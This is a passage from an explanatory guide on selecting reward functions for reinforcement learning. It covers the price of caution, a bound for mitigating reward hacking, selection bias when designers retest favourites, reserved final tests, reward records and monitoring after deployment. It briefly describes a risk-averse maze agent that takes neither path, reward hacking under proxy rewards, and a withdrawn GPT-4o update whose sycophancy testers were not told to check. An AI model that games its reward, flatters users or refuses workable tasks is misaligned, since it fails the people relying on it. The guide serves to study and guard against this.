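Caution can also stop an agent from completing its task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with a short path, where a guard sometimes appears, and a longer path with a fixed, acceptable cost. When the guard was rare enough, the risk-averse agent took neither path, probably because it had explored too little and overestimated the cost of the longer one.

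Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a formula that makes the price of caution explicit. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the written one on the behaviour of some trusted reference policy. After scaling both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there, a new policy $\pi$ improves on the reference policy by at least

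$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]^2}$$

where $R$ is the written reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the reference policy's. Take a mild policy with an average reward of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1.25, and a bold one with 2 and 13. If $r = 0.6$, the guaranteed improvements are 0.2 and −1.2, so the mild policy wins. If $r = 0.95$, they are about 0.79 and 0.96, and the bold policy wins.

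The choice therefore depends on a correlation with a reward that nobody can observe. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best $r$. They tried several values in each of five environments and chose values from 0.3 to 0.9. Their policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method's, as expected from policies trained for that, and were still competitive on the true reward. This suggests that caution need not reduce the true reward much when the designer can tune $r$.

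Being cautious where the candidates disagree does not protect against an error they all share. Ensembles of reward models have the same limitation. If two written rewards both omit lava, an agent that is cautious only where they disagree will drive into it. The lava robot did better because it considered many rewards that nobody had written.

Caution can also hinder learning. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated robot arm a bonus for trying actions whose rewards are uncertain, because comparing the results is informative. The bonus applies only while a judge is still available to compare trajectories. On most tasks, the arm succeeded sooner than it did with methods that lacked such a bonus. A designer can similarly seek out actions on which the candidate rewards disagree in a simulator, and avoid them at a customer's site.

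### How selection goes wrong

Even a good rule gives a bad answer if the designer keeps testing until a favourite passes. Suppose a flawed reward has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test by luck. If the designer makes ten harmless changes to it and repeats the test after each one, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

This is the same bias that comes from picking the best of many candidates, but the designer may not think of the ten versions as separate candidates.

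A test is most informative about reward functions that nobody adjusted to pass it. Suppose 20% of candidates are sound, and a test passes 95% of sound ones and 30% of flawed ones. A pass then raises the chance that a candidate is sound from 20% to 44%. But if the designer revises every candidate until it passes, sound and flawed candidates all pass, and the chance stays at 20% unless the revisions fixed the real fault. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* similarly argues that developers should keep some measures out of training, because what they leave out determines what they can still measure.

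Choosing the tests after seeing the results has a similar effect. If two rewards are equally good and the designer compares them on ten tests, there is about a 95% chance that the favourite wins at least three by luck. Reporting only those wins would make the favourite look clearly better.

Raters should not know which candidate is the favourite. Their instructions should list the faults that would disqualify a candidate. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style and had not explicitly mentioned sycophancy.

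### A reserved final test

The remedy is to set aside one test before the comparison begins and run it only on the winner. This test should include kinds of change that the earlier tests did not, such as a new building or a new group of users, and someone other than the reward's designer should keep it. The policy tested should be the exact version that will go into use, with all its changes combined.

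The designer should decide the pass mark and the number of trials before running the reserved test. About 300 trials without a serious failure are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious failures is below 1% under the test conditions. The designer should not use the test to choose between two finalists, since it would then be part of the selection. If the winner fails, the designer can study the failures and add the test to the ordinary set, but the next winner needs a new reserved test.

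A pass also means little if the test misses most faults. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something different if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%. If the test raises no false alarms, the true fault rate is 5% in the first case and about 3% in the second. Designers can estimate what share of faults a test catches by running it on policies with known faults.

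### Recording the choice

A short record makes it harder to change the rules quietly and easier to reconsider the choice later. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a longer document that developers update while a system is in use. It lists known failures, important measures that are not part of the reward, and the standards the system must meet. It also includes review dates, events that should trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes.

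A designer choosing between rewards can borrow the most relevant parts and add the rejected candidates. If the delivery company expects 35% of its sites to have new layouts and uses the average, its record might look like this:

| Reward | Decision | Reason | What would reopen the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep in reserve | Only 0.40 on wet floors | New layouts rise above 40% of sites |
| B | Keep in reserve | Only 0.60 in new layouts | New layouts fall below 29% of sites |
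| C | Use | Highest average at the expected share | A score below 0.30 at either kind of site |
| D | Reject | 0.10 in new layouts, below the minimum | A corrected version, with fresh tests |

The record should also give the date, the rule, the version of each reward and the result of the reserved test.

### What to watch after deployment

The table gives two things to measure, the mix of sites and the score at each kind of site. The designer should keep the two scores separate, as in testing. At least one measure should come from outside the reward, such as customer complaints or a regular human review of random episodes.

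The unused rewards can also help detect unfamiliar situations. Once the company has recorded the robot's movements, calculating their returns under A and B takes very little computation. If the rewards start to rank those movements differently much more often than they did in testing, the robot has probably encountered something new, and someone should review the episodes before the task score drops.

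Sometimes the system itself causes the change. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, California, where routing apps sent drivers through suburban streets that could not handle the traffic. A test on the old traffic pattern would have missed this, because the congestion appeared only after many drivers followed the apps' directions.

The team should reopen the choice immediately if there is a serious failure, a new kind of site, a stronger policy or a change in what the company wants. It can return to the rewards it kept in reserve, but it needs to retest them under the new conditions because their old scores came from a different policy or mix of sites.
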